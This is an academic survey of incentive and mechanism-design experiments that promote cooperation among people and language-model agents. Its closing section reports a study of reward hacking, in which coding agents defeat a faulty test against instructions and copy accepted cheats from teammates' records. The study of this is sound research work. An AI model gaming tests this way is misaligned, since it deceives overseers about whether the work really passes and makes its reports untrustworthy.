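The agents in the last section either planned ahead perfectly or learned only from past payoffs. People do some of both, and the day-care fine suggests that they also respond to what an incentive seems to mean. Language models can react to a game's description before playing the first round. Experiments with people and language models show how far the theory applies to them, although few vary incentives over time.

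### A fixed rule for dividing a shared fund

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner to divide the common fund in a game close to the one in *The Good Shepherd*. Four people play for ten rounds. One gets 10 coins per round, and the other three get equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Contributions grow by 60%, as in *The Good Shepherd*. If the fund is divided equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player earns the most by keeping every coin, whatever the others do.

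Koster and colleagues trained the planner to win votes from neural networks that imitated earlier human players. It had no memory, and they stopped its training before the test, so it was a fixed scheme. New groups played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which one to use again.

| Rival | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
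| Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% |
| Division by the fraction of their coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| A human referee | 62.4% |

Unlike the other rivals, the human referees could adapt, rewarding or punishing players for what they had done in earlier rounds. They had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Players still preferred the fixed rule. The referees responded too weakly to contributions and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. Referees with more practice might have done better, and the votes measured how popular a rule was, not how much players cooperated under it.

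Koster and colleagues also trained a second rule on simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings, like the agents in most of the theory. When all four people had the same number of coins, they liked the two rules about equally. When one had more, the second rule paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. A planner that works well with payoff-maximising learners may therefore fail with people, especially when they start from unequal positions.

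### A rule that depends on how much is left

The planner's task is harder when the resource can run out. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave four players a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the planner hands out units from the pool, and the players decide how much to return and keep the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%. If the planner hands out everything, the players must return about 71% of it to stop the pool from shrinking.

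Koster and colleagues compared four rules, with 40 groups playing 40 rounds under each. The mixed rule divides half the pool equally and the other half in proportion to what each player last returned. Inequality is the Gini coefficient of the players' earnings, which is 0 when everyone earns the same.

| Rule | Games that lasted with at least one player | Games that lasted with all four | Inequality |
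|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Under equal shares, players could keep everything and still get the same offer as the others, so the pool usually collapsed. Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again.

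Players earned about two and a half times as much under the trained planner as under proportional shares, the best of the other three. The planner was trained beforehand with networks that imitated people, and it did not keep learning during the experiment. But its offers depended on how players had behaved earlier in the current game, which makes it a dynamic intervention. When a player returned too little, the planner typically cut that player off for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to bring them back. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller.

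A simple formula based on this last habit worked about as well. The preprint of the same work, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), describes how it works. If the pool contains $R$ units, the formula divides a fraction

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. A full pool is therefore shared equally, but the equal part is only 32% when the pool is at 190 units and 10% at 180. Below 160 units, the rule is almost purely proportional.

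In a second experiment, again with 40 groups per rule, players earned more under both the formula and the trained planner than under proportional shares, with no detectable difference between the two. Inequality was lowest under the formula. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, players earned somewhat more under a retrained planner than under the formula, but their earnings were less equal. They rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. This preference may be partly due to the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but described the trained planner only as aiming to maximise everyone's earnings.

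People may be able to exploit a rule that responds to their behaviour. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but fell under proportional shares. So players showed no sign of learning to exploit the planner, although three games may have been too few for them to work out how.

Comparing the formula with proportional shares comes close to testing an adaptive incentive against a fixed one, because players knew both rules and only the formula changed its method of division as the pool shrank. But proportional shares may not be the best fixed division. A constant mixture with 20% equal shares, for example, might have beaten all three fixed rules in the first experiment, and Koster and colleagues did not test their planner against the best such mixture. No experiment here, with people or with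 language models, directly compares an adaptive incentive with the best fixed one.

### Advice about whom to play with

A planner that cannot give out rewards can still influence who interacts with whom. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, placed 16 people in a network for 15 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperated with all of their neighbours or defected on all of them. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1, so every link was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gained a player 0.05 whether the neighbour cooperated (greed) or defected (fear). The planner then suggested links to add or cut, which the players involved could accept or refuse.

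Cooperation started at about 70% on average. By the last round it had changed as follows:

| Planner's advice | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
| Change a random 30% of possible links | 13 | 57.0% |
| Connect cooperators and separate them from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

McKee and colleagues trained the planner in simulation, on bots fitted to data from human players, and then fixed its rule. The rule produced new advice in every round, based on the current network and the players' latest choices. It nearly always suggested linking cooperators with each other and cutting links between defectors. Early in the game, it also suggested linking many defectors to cooperators, and later it suggested cutting more of these mixed links. Defectors ended up with few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators.

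A much simpler planner based on these patterns worked equally well. Its probability of suggesting that a mixed link be cut rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. Cooperation fell when McKee and colleagues tested a planner that built a similar number of links but ignored what players had chosen, so the advice had to respond to behaviour. It is less clear whether the advice also had to change from round to round, because they did not test a version of the simple planner that treated mixed links the same way throughout.

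The learning models in earlier sections don't easily explain this result. Defectors kept earning more than cooperators under the trained planner, so replicator dynamics would predict a decline in cooperation. McKee and colleagues suggest that a preference for fairness and a tendency to conform also influenced the players. If so, a planner may be able to sustain cooperation among people without fully offsetting greed, at least for 15 rounds.

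### How many bots to deploy

A planner could place its own agents among people instead of advising them. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, used theory and simulations, with no human participants, to calculate how many bots the planner should use. Each ordinary member of a network plays with $k$ neighbours and tends to copy those who do well. The bots never change their rule. One type imitates tit-for-tat, giving cooperators the payoff from mutual cooperation and defectors the payoff from mutual defection. Neutral bots give everyone a payoff of zero.

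If cooperating costs $c$ and gives the other player $b$, ordinary members cooperate more than half the time in the long run once the share of tit-for-tat bots exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{(c/b)\,k-1}{k-1}.$$

In the main example, each member has four neighbours and the cost is 29% of the benefit, so the threshold is 4.8% for tit-for-tat bots and 16.7% for neutral bots. Fewer bots are needed if they differentiate more strongly between cooperators and defectors. Doubling the difference in what the tit-for-tat bots give the two groups lowers the threshold to 2.8%.

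Beyond a certain point, adding bots reduces cooperation. In the same example, the equations give 42% cooperation among ordinary members with no bots. That share peaks at about 78% when tit-for-tat bots make up 41% of the network, or at about 56% when neutral bots make up 48%. A few bots shield cooperators from defectors, but a large number separate cooperators from one another and leave defectors with fewer cooperative neighbours to copy.

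A network in which 40% of members are bots would be expensive to run, and people might not want to join it. The threshold of about 5% is a more practical target, but it comes from a model in which payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy. There was also a threshold and an optimum in simulations where language models ran the bots, which could then respond to their neighbours in more varied ways.

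### Language models under four sets of rules

Researchers can put the same language-model agents under very different mechanisms, because the agents can follow any rules that a prompt can describe. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CoopEval* with six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o. They told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. When the models played a game only once, the recent ones almost always defected.

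Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's choice depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

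The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The rules then stayed the same throughout play, so none of the four is a planner that adjusts its incentives. The contracts are fixed schemes in the strict sense, and they balance the budget.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result if users gradually switch to the models that earn the most, which Tewolde and colleagues simulated with replicator dynamics.

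| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the history of partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own history | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so their results depend on which equilibrium the models reach. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts may do well because they state the new incentives explicitly. The article also cautions that the experiment compares particular versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with an agreed norm for judging past behaviour might rank higher.

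The language models did not always respond to incentives as theory predicts. In theory, players cooperate more when another round is more likely, because they have more reason to protect the relationship. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The change made little difference under repetition, and under reputation the models cooperated more when further rounds were less likely.

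The models also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or because it appears often in training data. A model trained on many discussions of the game may choose tit-for-tat without reasoning about why it works. If so, its success would be poor evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar dilemma.

The near-perfect scores after selection arose because the least successful models became rarer in the simulation. No model learned anything, so the result describes how a market for agents might change over time, not how one agent would respond to a planner.

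### A message compared with a course of lessons

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested two ways to promote cooperation without changing payoffs. In the first, four agents playing a Stag Hunt could each send a one-word message before choosing. This raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in a group of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in a group with two pairs of related models.

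The message could remove fear, because an agent that expects the others to hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare. It did much less to reduce greed. Madmoun and Lahlou also allowed messages in a ten-round public goods game where four players could pay to punish each other. The players shared a fund that grew by a factor of either 1.6 or 4.

| Growth factor | Messages | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
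|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

When contributions were multiplied by 1.6, messages led to larger contributions, but other agents exploited and punished those that announced good intentions, and the average payoff fell by almost a third. When the factor was 4, a contributor got back the whole token, so an agent gained nothing by keeping it, and messages were enough to produce full cooperation. A planner who measured only contributions would have counted the case with a factor of 1.6 as a success too.

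The second approach was a curriculum, in which agents played a series of simpler games before the public goods game. After each game, another language model wrote a lesson about strategy, which Madmoun and Lahlou added to the agents' prompts. The full curriculum reduced average payoffs by 27.4%, from 211.7 with no preparation to 153.6. A single preparatory game reduced them by 6%.

The early games were short Prisoner's Dilemmas, where defection is profitable, and the agents carried this conclusion into a longer game where cooperation could have been profitable. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as considering the options carefully, agents that played the same games earned 251.1, so the written lessons rather than the games had caused the harm. Like the day-care fine, the course had effects that outlasted it, but the experimenters could have removed them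 by deleting the text.

A course that began with coordination games might have helped, but Madmoun and Lahlou did not test one. Their experiment therefore compares a good message with a badly chosen course, and it uses four models that are now well behind the best.

### Agents that read their incentives

The learners in earlier sections slowly discover which action earns them the most. A language model's weights do not change while it plays, so it can learn from earlier rounds only through the text it sees. But it can also calculate which action earns it the most from a description of the game, and some recent models do this so accurately that interventions have little left to steer.

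Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave agents a choice between a certain reward of 0.35 and paying a cost $k$ to uncover a danger to another agent. Uncovering it earns a team reward of 1, of which the agent receives a share $\alpha$. Helping is always worthwhile for the group at the costs tested, but it pays the agent only if

$$\alpha>0.35+k .$$

With a cost of 0.1, for example, the agent needs more than 45% of the reward. GPT-5.6 Sol helped in every case just above this threshold and in none just below it. A planner could tell such an agent once about a large enough bonus, and it would respond immediately, as k-implementation assumes.

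Claude Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off, even though it could always identify the action with the higher payoff. A bonus for helping would therefore have made almost no difference. But this willingness to help did not carry over to a fuller version of the game, where both agents made their own choices. There it helped in 55.6% of cases when helping cost nothing and in none when it cost 0.4.

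Perrault and Wilder (2026) give a reason for such differences in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. Researchers can pay people, but it is unclear what counts as a reward for a language model, so experiments usually rely on the model acting as if imaginary points mattered. Perrault and Wilder found that changing the task description or the suggested role could greatly change how much a model cooperated. A model that responds correctly to a bonus in an experiment can therefore follow that incentive, but it might ignore the same incentive in a real job.

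No planner adjusts payments during play in any of these language-model experiments. The experiments test whether agents understand an incentive and act on it, which is the first requirement for a fixed scheme. They provide much less evidence about whether changing the incentive over time would help.

### When to stop a bad example

Timing may matter more when agents can copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem where one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to trick the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

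In Vaid's experiment, an automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, which works like a badly designed incentive. When Vaid told agents working alone how the check worked, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that was not told. This cheating is not defection in a social dilemma, because an agent that cheats does not gain at a teammate's expense.

Copying had a much larger effect. Agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat there also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the older model GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

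Punishing the first cheat afterwards gave only partial protection. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. These agents may have learned from the record how to pass the faulty test, even if it also discouraged cheating.

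Warnings from honest teammates worked better, provided that the record had not already marked the cheat as accepted. When the cheat had no such label, 61 of 80 agents copied it without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about a cheat labelled as accepted. Vaid concludes that warnings should come before the system accepts the work. However, the experiment changed the label and not the time of the warning, so it shows that warnings are less effective against accepted cheats but doesn't test whether earlier warnings work better.

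Vaid also tracked cheating over several rounds in networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network cheated throughout. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% if they posted warnings. Delay is therefore harmful, as it is in the Stag Hunt, but how harmful depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time.

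Agents could also keep the habit after the example was gone. Within a single conversation, on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The planner can therefore undo most of this effect by restarting the agents, which it could not do with the parents in Haifa. But a restarted agent may pick up the habit again if it can still read the accepted cheat in the shared record.
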